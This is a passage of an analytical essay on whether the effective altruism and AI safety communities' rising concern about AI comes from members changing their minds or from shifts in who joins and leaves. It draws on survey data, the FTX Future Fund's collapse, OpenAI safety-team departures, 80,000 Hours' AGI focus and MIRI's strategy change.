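A person can be furious with EA's leaders and still think AI exactly as dangerous as before, so satisfaction with the community doesn't measure beliefs about AI. Respondents to the EA Survey don't give a probability of catastrophe, but they do rate how much of a priority various causes should be, including reducing risks from AI, from 1 (no resources) to 5 (the top priority). These ratings are only loosely related to p(doom). For instance, someone might have rated AI safety a higher priority after FTX's money vanished because it had become short of funds.

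The collapse could plausibly have raised this rating by changing who stayed in EA. Rethink Priorities found that people who favoured longtermist causes, those usually justified by their effect on the distant future, were less concerned about the crisis on every question about concerns. In the survey, these causes include AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, though many people work on them for the sake of people alive today. People who favoured these causes also trusted the central organisations more and were less inclined to stop associating with EA in public. People who favoured global poverty and mental health were more concerned and more inclined to dissociate. If more of the second group left, the average priority given to AI would rise even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

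One reader of the results predicted that the community would become more longtermist and more "hardcore". Another replied that the differences between more and less engaged people were small. For example, when asked whether EA should look very different after the crisis, mildly engaged people averaged about 4.2 on a seven-point scale and highly engaged people about 3.7.

A rough calculation shows how much selective departure could shift the group's average preference for longtermist causes. In the 2022 survey, this preference had a correlation of 0.29 with expecting to be involved in EA three years later. Suppose the fifth of members with the weakest expectation of staying had all left. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, the leavers' preference for longtermist causes would have averaged 0.4 standard deviations below the whole group's, and their departure would have raised the group's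 average by about 0.1 standard deviations.

This shift is modest for such a large exodus, but a survey of two or three thousand people can easily detect it. A statistically significant rise in the priority given to AI would therefore not be evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

The priority of AI rose between 2022 and 2024, drawing level with global poverty and health at the top of the list. If this had happened because longtermists stayed while others left, all the longtermist causes should have risen. Pedersen and Moss, who analysed the 2024 answers, report that only AI risk and animal welfare had risen since 2022, and that biosecurity had fallen. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* that these two are also the only causes to have risen steadily since the survey first included them, so their rise began well before FTX failed.

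This is strong evidence against a general exodus of people who disliked longtermism, but it does not rule out a narrower one. In the 2023 follow-up, 16% of those who explained their dissatisfaction gave the movement's excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason. If people left over AI in particular, only the AI rating would rise. Such departures would still change the movement's composition, but FTX would not be their main cause.

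An increase in the share of highly engaged people would fit the pattern across causes fairly well, since they rate both AI and animal welfare higher than other respondents do. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that their share grew in earlier years, from 44% of respondents in 2019 to 55% in 2022. But the AI rating rose among both more and less engaged respondents over that period, so the growing share of engaged people doesn't fully explain the rise. If they rated AI half a point higher than others, the increase of 11 percentage points in their share would have added only about 0.06 points to the average rating.

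The share of respondents who were highly engaged seems not to have changed between 2022 and 2024. In 2024, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents, 11.7% of the rest, and 28.7% of the whole sample said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an impactful cause. These figures imply that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged, as in 2022, so a change in engagement, at least as the survey measures it, cannot explain the latest rise.

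The 2024 survey also contains more direct evidence about who was leaving. Respondents who gave AI a high priority were hardly more likely to expect to stay in EA than those who gave it a low one, and the relation was flat apart from a slight rise at the bottom of the scale. If people were still leaving because they gave AI a low priority, the relation should have been steeper.

The flat line in 2024 is compatible with the selection hypothesis if the selection had already taken place. The people who cared least about AI and most wanted to leave would have gone by then, leaving those whose views on AI had not driven them away. The change from a correlation of 0.29 in 2022 to a nearly flat line two years later fits that account, but it could also have arisen because the two surveys measured different things. The 2022 figure used the gap between a person's ratings of longtermist and other causes,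 while the 2024 result used the AI rating alone.

On balance, the selection hypothesis explains less than it first seemed to. The rise in ratings was specific to AI, began before the collapse and continued through two years in which AI changed enormously. But these facts don't measure how many individual respondents raised their ratings.

Any such analysis also has to allow for people who stop identifying with effective altruism but continue the same work. In the 2023 follow-up, 31% of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. An AI safety researcher who no longer identifies with effective altruism may skip the next EA Survey and be counted as having left, despite still working in AI safety. Such departures would lower EA's average rating of AI, so selection after FTX could have either raised or lowered that average.

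### A second shock inside the same survey

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the survey closed. The yearly averages mix the effects of the two shocks, but the individual answers have dates. People who rated AI's priority in the first week of November had seen neither event, those who answered between the middle and the end of the month had seen only the FTX collapse, and those who answered in December had seen both.

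Comparing AI ratings across these three periods would have been a rare chance to separate the shocks, but the published analysis by date covers only satisfaction. The comparison would have the same weakness as the one for satisfaction, but worse. Highly engaged people answer early and rate AI higher, so the average AI rating would tend to fall over the weeks even if nobody's view had changed. The comparison would therefore have to be between people with similar levels of engagement. The last month would probably still show little, because many people took longer than that to form an opinion of ChatGPT.

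### Matched people and cohorts

The clearest published evidence on whether individual members changed their priorities is much older. Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* reports that people who answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys had become less likely to rate global poverty a top or near-top cause. Because the comparison follows the same people, it shows updating. Newcomers in 2017 were more favourable to global poverty than veterans, so their entry pushed average support for it up while support among existing members fell.

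In 2019 the organisers asked people directly whether they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those who had, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards the long-term future. Among people who had first chosen climate change, 46% later chose the long-term future or existential risk, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. Many individuals therefore moved in the same direction as the averages. But these answers depend on memory and come only from people who stayed. Someone who joined to work on AI, lost interest and left the movement would not have been there to report the opposite change.

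Studies that match people across surveys will overstate departures if they count everyone who fails to reappear as having left. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 How Long Do EAs Stay* used two methods to estimate how many people remain in EA after four or five years. Looking for the same email addresses in later surveys gave about 16%, while comparing the number of people who reported joining in a given year from one survey to the next gave about 60%. The organisers trust the larger figure more because people change their email addresses.

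Matching respondents across surveys can still settle a dispute about composition, as it did after the 2024 survey for a question unrelated to AI. The share of respondents who placed themselves on the political left had fallen since 2022. A reader thought it unlikely that so many people had changed their politics, and suggested that leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. The survey team linked the data and found that about 77% of those on the left in 2022 could not be matched to a 2024 response, compared with 73% of those on the centre-left and 74% of those in the centre. Among matched respondents who gave their politics both times, 61 of the 228 who had been on the left now called themselves centre-left, while only 7 of 292 had moved the other way.

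The data from the FTX collapse pointed mostly to people changing their answers, rather than to one faction leaving. The reader's guess that a faction must have left because it liked the movement less after the scandal was reasonable, and it had the same form as the selection hypothesis about AI.

By the counts in that reply, about 730 of the roughly 3,200 people who gave identifying details in 2022 can be linked to their 2024 responses. All of them had the chance to rate AI in both years. If individual changes in the AI rating have a standard deviation of about one point, their average change could be estimated to within 0.07 points, far more precisely than the comparison of satisfaction in the 2023 follow-up. The estimate would show how much of the rise in AI's priority came from people who stayed, though it would not separate the effect of FTX from that of ChatGPT.

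The 2022 answers of the other 2,500 or so are also useful. The selection hypothesis predicts that people who gave AI a low rating in 2022 were more likely to be missing in 2024, and a table like the one for political views would show whether they were. Many of the missing will still belong to EA and will only have skipped a survey or changed their email address. That matters less here than for estimating retention, because people who doubt the importance of AI have no obvious reason to change their email addresses more often than anyone else.

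## The loss of FTX money and who left or stopped joining

The FTX collapse changed how people felt about EA, and it also cost some of them their income. A researcher whose grant never arrives may have to take another job even though their beliefs haven't changed. The loss of funding is therefore attractive as a natural experiment, because it can change who works in AI safety without giving anyone a new argument about AI.

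### What the Future Fund gave and promised

Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that opened in February 2022. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million, and 61 were for the EA movement itself, worth $34 million. Fortune (2022) reported that the total had reached about $160 million by September.

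*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August 2022, though some of those grants may never have been paid. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in the whole of 2023. (Press reports at the time gave a figure of more than $530 million for AI-related organisations, but that included investments in companies.)

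Much of the money that went to individuals helped them enter the field. The fund made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research, mostly in AI safety. It also offered up to $490,000 for a nine-week course to teach machine learning and safety to up to 100 students. Losing a funder like this should stop at least as many people from joining as it causes to leave.

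People who would have joined the field with FTX money are hard to trace. The fund had set aside over $100 million for "regrantors", more than 100 people whom it allowed to choose grants themselves, and by mid-June they had used about $31 million. The rest was not yet promised to anyone in particular. The people who would have received it are not on any list of grantees, and most of them probably never knew they would have been funded. A survey of the field cannot include them because they never joined it.

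Around the time FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Nobody seems to have published a total for the promises it broke. Howcroft describes a student who had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, counting on a promised $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. The college gave the student until 31 January to find other funding, and the student left on 1 February. Nothing in the account suggests that the student had changed their mind about the subject.

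People who had already received their money might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law can require recipients to give back payments made in the 90 days before a filing. Some grantees also felt that the money belonged to FTX's customers. In practice, repayments went back further than 90 days. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other EA projects, paid the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new managers looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety.

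Repaying a grant did not always mean losing staff. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center announced that it would return $1.25 million, most of which it had not spent, and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In an EA Forum discussion started by habryka, a commenter cited a court filing that described suing many smaller recipients as uneconomical. Grantees could not have relied on this in early 2023, when FTX still had well over a year to bring claims.

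Other funders replaced part of the loss. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had not received their FTX money, or who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It gave individuals $753,162 for career transitions, not counting its support for organisations. If these grants averaged $25,000, the median AI safety grant at the Long-Term Future Fund, they helped about 30 people. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that specialises in individuals and small projects, reported its own shortfall of about $450,000 a month. An established organisation could therefore replace FTX's money much more easily than a student could.

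### Money and scandal arrived together

The effect of losing FTX money on grantees is hard to isolate because the collapse also damaged trust in the movement's leaders, as the surveys in late 2022 found. Grantees were probably closer to those leaders than most members were. When the Future Fund launched, it named Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, as part of its team. It later gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, a grantmaker that listed MacAskill and the fund's chief executive as advisers.

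If a grantee left the field and now thinks AI is less dangerous than before, the lost money may not be the cause. They may have stopped trusting the people who had persuaded them, in which case they would have changed their mind even if the grant had been paid in full.

The collapse also affected people who had never applied to the fund. That November, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and building the EA community for about a month, and announced that it would fund a smaller share of proposals from then on. It expected more applicants now that FTX's money was gone, but it also cited a fall in its own assets, driven mainly by the stock market, and growth in the number of people seeking grants. Researchers who relied on Open Philanthropy faced a milder version of the same shock, partly for reasons unrelated to FTX. Comparing them with Future Fund grantees would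 therefore understate the effect of losing money, and Open Philanthropy's help for grantees who had lost funding would shrink the difference further.

ChatGPT was released nineteen days after the bankruptcy. Comparing groups of grantees removes its effect on beliefs only if it changed both groups' beliefs equally. ChatGPT also created jobs, so by spring some people who lost a grant in November may have found AI work that would not have existed a year earlier.

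### The comparison that is missing

Economists have made this kind of comparison for American biomedical research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories that depended on the National Institutes of Health's main research grant, which lasts four or five years before it needs renewal. The money for an approved renewal sometimes arrives late. Tham and colleagues used only grants that the agency eventually renewed, so every laboratory had passed the same review. More than a fifth of these grants had a funding gap of over 30 days. The researchers linked the people paid from each grant to tax records, and compared those in interrupted laboratories with those in laboratories whose money came on time.

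In laboratories with a single such grant, an interruption made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Faculty, tenured or not, showed no effect on where they worked, and neither did anyone in laboratories with several of these grants. About half of the people pushed out of American jobs seem to have left the country, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most had probably left science too.

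This is good evidence that a gap in funding can drive people out of research without any scandal or new argument. It also suggests looking for the same effect in AI safety among junior people with one funder. But Tham and colleagues had no data on people's beliefs, and a late renewal is a much smaller shock than the loss of a funder.

No comparable study of Future Fund grantees seems to exist. Such a study would need to separate the effects of losing money from those of being associated with FTX, which it could do by comparing three groups of people.

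| Group | Lost income in November 2022 | Linked to FTX as a grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a Future Fund grant that never came | Yes | Yes |
| Had already received a small Future Fund grant | No, though some feared having to repay it | Yes |
| Had a similar grant from another funder | No, though renewals became harder | No |

Comparing the top two groups would mostly show the effect of the money, because everyone in them had been approved by the same funder and shared the same embarrassment afterwards. Comparing people the Future Fund had paid with people funded elsewhere would mostly show the effect of the scandal. The design assumes that payment dates had little to do with what grantees believed. That is plausible where the date followed a university term, as it did for the Cambridge student, but less plausible if the fund paid its favourite projects first.

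Some of the data needed to study this exists, including archived copies of the grants the fund published. The fund also received over 1,700 applications to its open call, and its first reviewers scored about 20% of them at least 6 out of 10. It funded 18% of those, which leaves roughly 280 well-rated applicants whom it turned down. Following them up would show how many people with plans similar to the grantees' entered the field without the fund's money.

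The fund gave some of its regrantors a budget and let others only recommend grants, and it assigned people to the two schemes partly at random. When the fund closed, the people with budgets lost more influence and income than the people without. A researcher could compare how many from each group still work in the field. But there were only about 160 people in total, and more than half of the regrantors had not made a grant by June, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

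Small numbers also limit the main comparison. If each group had 100 people and a tenth of the unaffected group left anyway, the 95% interval for the difference in departures would extend about 8 percentage points either side of the estimate. The comparison could easily miss an effect as large as the one on young biomedical researchers. To learn anything about beliefs, the researchers would also need answers from before November 2022, which few grantees are likely to have given.

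The same arithmetic limits how much these exits could have moved the field's average. Suppose, generously, that 100 of the roughly 400 full-time staff in 2022 had depended on the Future Fund, and that 20 of them had to leave. If those 20 put the probability of catastrophe 10 points lower than everyone else did, their departure would have raised the average by

$$\frac{20}{400} \times 10 = 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

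A survey of a few dozen people could not detect that. The average might not have risen at all. The fund chose grantees partly because they wanted to work on catastrophic risks, so the people who lost its funding may have been more worried than average, in which case their leaving would have lowered the average.

### Participation in effective altruism after November 2022

Evidence about the wider movement is easier to find. In October 2023, a member of the EA community compiled the public data, mostly from the dashboards of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the donation platform EA Funds.

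| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers, average monthly change | +289 | −153 |
| New pledges at Giving What We Can | | About 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022 |
| Monthly donors through EA Funds, compared with a year earlier | Higher in every month since 2017 | About 10% lower in early 2023, 20% lower by September |
| Logged-in users of the EA Forum, compared with a year earlier | 143% higher in October 2022 | Unchanged in August 2023 |

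(Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity.)

The newsletter gives the cleanest interrupted time series. It lost subscribers in only one of the 29 months before the collapse, and only four that month, but in the nine months after the collapse it shrank on average. The number of donors also fell abruptly. December brought in an average of 36% more donors than November in the previous five years, but only 6% more in 2022.

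Readers of the compilation disputed the size of the effect more than its existence. The head of Giving What We Can agreed that the collapse had done more damage than people recognised, and saw a sharp drop in daily pledges in mid-November. But new pledges come in bursts, after a popular podcast or at New Year, and 2022 had been an exceptional year, with heavy promotion of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, so any later period would look weak by comparison. Giving What We Can had also not run its normal pledge drive that December, because the board of Effective Ventures had told it to pause its campaigns while dealing with the legal consequences of the bankruptcy. The compiler answered that the missing December drive could hardly explain low numbers in February and March.

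Other organisations had also cut back on outreach, so fewer people may have joined because fewer were invited. The compiler accepted this as a possible cause, more for newsletter subscriptions than for activity on the Forum, and stressed that the compilation was about what had happened and not why. That is a fair defence, but it means that a fall in joining is not necessarily evidence that people rejected EA's ideas, since some may never have heard of EA because lawyers had advised against outreach.

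Another objection was that donors had lost money in the slump in cryptocurrencies and technology shares. The compiler replied that Bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value in the year before FTX failed, while the measures turned down just after the failure. A slump also would not explain why people spent less time on a discussion site. But the head of Giving What We Can reported that large donations had been falling since early 2022, so the economy probably explains part of the decline in donations, if not the decline in participation.

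A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, thought the movement had returned to a normal rate of growth. Some of the charity's own figures dipped in early 2023, but on the whole they held up much better than the others. This explanation is reasonable for the Forum, because no website can more than double its users every year. It is less convincing for the newsletter, which had grown steadily for years before its growth reversed. One reader added that the public discovered AI in 2023, which should have brought many new people to EA. If so, even flat numbers that year would be a shortfall.

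### Fewer newcomers or more departures

None of this shows that members left. The public figures give only the net change in newsletter subscribers, which is the number who join minus the number who leave. Suppose that before the collapse 700 people subscribed each month and 411 unsubscribed, a net gain of 289. If departures stayed at 411 and new subscriptions fell to 258, the newsletter would lose 153 subscribers a month. It would lose the same number if new subscriptions stayed at 700 and departures rose to 853. Only the second case includes hundreds of extra departures that disillusionment might explain. The compiler asked the organisations for the separate counts and for data on whether people who had already pledged were still giving.

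Measures that count only newcomers fell. New pledges dropped, even allowing for the inflated comparison with 2022, and visits to the page that introduces EA to beginners fell to their lowest level since 2017, although that decline may have begun in early 2022. No measure tracks departures as directly. Giving What We Can's count of active givers had grown for years but flattened or declined slightly from the start of 2023, as one would expect if fewer people joined and others kept leaving at the usual rate. The public data therefore support a drop in entry fairly well. A wave of exits is possible, but the data can be explained without one.

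Entry has since recovered. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, report that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, from exploring the ideas to committing a career to them. The target had been 7.5–10%. They describe the declines of 2023 and 2024 as moderate. The fall in pledges suggests a much sharper decline, but the CEA figures measure participation in one organisation's programmes, not giving.

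Participation can recover to its earlier level without the same people returning. If engagement had fallen by 10% in each of the two bad years, 81 of every 100 participants would have remained, and growth of 20–25% would bring the total back to between 97 and 101. At least a sixth of them would then be people who had not taken part the year before. Someone comparing the movement's average beliefs in 2022 and 2025 might wrongly assume, because the two groups were about the same size, that the membership had hardly changed.

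The Centre's spending rose by only 0.4% in 2025, so the extra participants did not require a large new source of money, although the Centre may have moved money towards recruiting. Part of the growth came from better recruiting technique. For example, the share of visitors to its main website who signed up for the newsletter rose from 0.6% to 2.6%. If recruiters can quadruple sign-ups without anyone becoming more sympathetic to EA, a fall in sign-ups is weak evidence that people had become less sympathetic.

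### Leaving effective altruism is not leaving AI safety

By rough counts, the number of AI safety staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, a period that includes both years of decline in the Centre's programmes. Participation in EA is therefore a poor proxy for membership of the AI safety field. Pledges are an especially poor one, because only about 10% of pledgers' donations go to causes justified by the distant future, including AI safety, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The figures from 80,000 Hours, which helps people find jobs in AI safety, are a better proxy, and they were less affected.

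New employers and funders with no special tie to EA help explain the difference. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, an association of AI companies announced $10 million for safety research, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants. The American National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million a year, with some help from Open Philanthropy. By the same overview's estimate, four AI companies were already spending about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, as much as the Future Fund had given the field in total.

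Some researchers leave EA but stay in AI safety, and other people may leave AI safety but stay in EA. Someone who lost a grant might return to an ordinary job but keep donating and reading the EA Forum, and a study of beliefs about AI should count that person as having left AI safety.

The change of funders may have affected the field's beliefs more than people leaving did. People who joined through a government taskforce or a company had not necessarily spent years reading EA's arguments about extinction, which is another reason newcomers in these years may have lowered the field's average belief in extinction risk.

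### Money from Anthropic

The field may soon face the opposite shock, a sudden increase in funding. Anthropic, an AI company with several EA-minded founders and employees, listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, according to the same article. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the largest charities in the world.

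Most of the money has not arrived. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard found that charities were preparing to grow but not counting on immediate gifts. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since donors are also considering global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare. But a tiny share would be enough to transform the field, since one thousandth of the founders' pledge is $112 million, more than three times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety.

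The inflow will be a worse natural experiment than the FTX collapse in one respect, because everybody can see it coming. A student who expects plenty of jobs in 2027 may start retraining in 2026, so entry could rise before any grant is made. Anthropic is worth so much because its systems have become so capable, and that progress also gives members a reason to change their forecasts. Some people who believe that companies like Anthropic are making the danger worse may refuse its employees' money, while people who approve of the company take it. The new money could then change the mix of opinions among people employed in the field, even if nobody changed their mind.

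## Changes of strategy at OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and MIRI

OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and MIRI have all changed strategy since 2023 in ways that affected who works in AI safety and where. FTX collapsed for reasons unrelated to what people in AI safety believed about AI, but when an organisation inside the field changes strategy, its leaders' beliefs have often changed first. The decision can still surprise a junior researcher whose team closes or a student whose application falls under a new admissions rule.

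### The departures from OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Three board members who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Few employees can have expected the crisis, so it looks useful as a shock.

More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a public letter calling for Altman's return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The letter is the closest thing to a census of staff opinion at the time, but it was about who should run the company, not how dangerous AI is. People also signed in a hurry, with little information and with their shares in the company at stake. At least one signatory changed their mind after more information came out.

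OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had already left that year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

The best estimate of the losses comes from Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and about 16 of them remained by August. Together, that article and the earlier Fortune article name 13 people who had left, which is consistent with a loss of about 14. Other articles from that autumn put the loss at "half" or "more than half" of the safety staff, but they seem to rely on the same estimate.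 OpenAI defended its safety record to Goldman but didn't give its own figure.

Kokotajlo's count ends in August 2024, so it covers only one wave of departures. It leaves out Miles Brundage, one of the earliest signers of the letter supporting Altman, who resigned that October. The same month, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led and moved its staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). The count also leaves out anyone who left in 2025 or 2026.

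Leike said he left because the team had struggled to get computing power and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo had joined hoping that OpenAI would become more responsible as it approached AGI, but had lost that hope. He also described a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research about the risks. He suspected that others who left had similar concerns, but could not speak for all of them.

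The leavers changed their minds about OpenAI, but this doesn't suggest that they had become less worried about AI. Someone who concludes that a leading developer is careless might well raise their estimate of the risk. A survey limited to the probability of catastrophe would not measure their view of OpenAI, which was the belief that had changed most.

The board crisis was also only one cause of the departures that followed it. Kokotajlo had been thinking of leaving before November 2023, and told Goldman that the crisis "sealed the deal". Comparing departures in the months before and after the crisis would overstate its effect, because some employees would have left anyway.

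### Leaving an employer without leaving the field

Many of the best-known people who left OpenAI kept working on advanced AI and its dangers. Sutskever founded an AI company, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had taken over Leike's role, moved to Anthropic, as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike also went to Anthropic. Whether Sutskever's company belongs to the AI safety field depends on how we define the field, but someone who does alignment research at Anthropic instead of OpenAI has clearly not left it.

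Moves of this kind can change the average view at both organisations while the field's average stays the same. Suppose OpenAI has 30 safety researchers, of whom 14 put the probability of catastrophe at 40% and 16 put it at 20%, for an average of 29%. If the 14 then join another company whose 28 safety researchers average 46%, OpenAI's average drops to 20% and the other company's drops to 44%. Both averages fall even though none of the 58 people has changed their view.

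Some people also leave and later return. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that several key employees of Murati's company, Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI that January. They were not a safety team, but their return shows that surveys spaced far apart can miss such moves. Someone who answered at OpenAI in early 2024, left, and answered there again in 2026 would count as a stayer, and any change in their views while they were elsewhere would be mistaken for an effect of staying.

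### What staying at OpenAI reveals

Nobody seems to have published a survey of what OpenAI's staff believe about the risks of AI, before or after any of these events. The 16 who remained may not have been the less worried half, because people had strong reasons to stay that had little to do with their beliefs, including shares that could be worth more than everything else they owned.

Kokotajlo left without signing OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, giving up money equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. The journalist Kelsey Piper had uncovered the agreement's terms, which a MIRI newsletter summarises. Leavers who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could never criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Someone who gives up that much money to be able to speak probably holds strong views.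 Someone who stays may hold weaker views, may hold the same views but have less savings, or may think they can do more good from inside.

The agreement penalised speaking more than leaving, since anyone willing to keep quiet could leave and keep their shares. It therefore affected what we know about people's reasons for leaving more than it affected how many left. After the press reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. That might have provided a small natural experiment, because a rise in outspoken departures afterwards would suggest that the penalty had been deterring people. But the reports appeared in the same month that OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which gave the same people another reason to leave.

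Some of those who remained kept doing similar research on other teams, and Kokotajlo still had friends working on AGI safety there. Kokotajlo worried about groupthink among them, because the majority view and people's incentives shape what counts as reasonable inside a company. With the most worried people gone, the others might become less worried, which would be the second stage of evaporative cooling in reverse. The mechanism is plausible, but Kokotajlo was describing former colleagues from outside, and there are no answers from before and after the departures to show whether any of them changed their estimates.

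OpenAI as a whole changed mostly through hiring. It had about 1,700 employees by October 2024, so at least 55% had joined since the letter about Altman, even if everyone who could have signed it had stayed. The newcomers could easily account for any difference in outlook between the OpenAI of 2023 and that of late 2024.

### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

In March 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours decided to focus its active effort on helping the arrival of AGI go well. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the charity's staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence laws and norms. The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was mainly in how urgent it considered the problem.

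The statement about five years earlier must reflect some individuals changing their views, but an organisation can also come to hold shorter timelines by hiring people who already hold them. The charity had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in 2020 and 37 in 2024, so even if none of the original staff had left, roughly 60% of the 2024 workforce had joined since 2020.

The decision affected recruitment. The charity stopped planning new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI, although it kept the old ones online, and set a higher bar for advertising jobs in other areas. Its advisers still spoke to people who wanted to work on, say, animal welfare, but those applicants now needed to be stronger to get a call. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports that a higher bar for applications had cut the number of advising calls by about 20%, and that advisers had begun to seek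 out people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

The charity was becoming more selective well before the announcement, as the review's own figures show.

| Advising | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

A simple comparison of 2024 with 2025 would therefore overstate how much the new strategy increased selectivity, which had been rising since 2021. Advisers had also been prioritizing people interested in AI before the strategy changed.

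The charity made other changes at almost the same time. It separated from Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025, then decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year because its advertisements were not attracting enough of the people it most wanted. In July it released a video about an AI scenario that drew more than three million views in its first month. People who find a careers service through a frightening film about AI probably differ from those who find it through an advertisement for career advice, whatever the admissions policy.

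Some readers of the announcement feared that the field would lose people who would have come to AI less directly. One argued in the comments on the EA Forum version that 80,000 Hours had been valuable because it could help people who were not ready to accept a single worldview, and that smaller projects could not quickly replace it. A staff member conceded that the charity might lose some of its traditional audience, and that this could even reduce its impact on AI. But the old approach risked missing other audiences and failing to convey how urgent the staff thought the problem was.

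The two sides disagreed about selection and persuasion, though neither used those terms. Suppose the old service took on 100 people, 40 of whom already thought AI was the most important problem, and persuaded half of the other 60. It would produce 70 recruits for AI safety, 30 of whom had changed their minds. If a stricter service took on 80 people, 64 of them already convinced, and also persuaded half of the rest, it would produce 72 recruits, only 8 of whom had changed their minds. The field would grow at about the same rate but rely much more on people who agreed with it from the start.

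### Comparing recruits from before and after

The charity may already have the data to check whether something like this happened. Its advising application asks people which problems they think are most pressing and what careers they are considering. The answers are dated, come from both accepted and rejected applicants, and describe what people thought before they spoke to an adviser.

A researcher could use advising applications to follow the change through each stage of recruitment. If more applicants named AI after March 2025, that would show a change in who applied, whereas a higher acceptance rate among those applicants would show a change in how advisers selected people. Asking the same applicants again a year later would show how many had changed their minds, and including the rejected ones would show how many did so without advice.

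The higher bar also meant that advisers turned down some people in 2025 whom they would have accepted a year earlier. Cutting calls by 20% from the 2024 level means about 260 fewer a year. Matching the rejected applicants with similar people who got a call in 2024 would help show whether the advice affects who enters the field and what they come to believe. This works only if advisers recorded their assessments and judged people the same way in both years.

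AI kept advancing over this period, so applicants in 2026 would name AI more often than applicants in 2024 even if the charity had changed nothing. Monthly figures would help separate the two effects, because the announcement came on a single day and public concern about AI grows more gradually. The months just after the announcement would be the most informative, since the charity's advice continued to change. By May 2026, according to Qureshi (2026), the charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd was arguing that the automation of AI research within a few years should reshape people's career decisions.

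Advising is also only one route into a job. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes a survey of employers that found about 181 new placements through its job board. The employers were as satisfied as in 2024, but the board was sending them more weak candidates. De Santis reports that the charity's headhunters have helped place more than 40 people since 2025, from a database of over 16,000. Headhunters approach people who may not have been looking for a new job, so these recruits never fill in an application form that records what they believed beforehand.

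### MIRI turns from research to communication

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on technical research into how to build very capable AI safely. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. That May, it said its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

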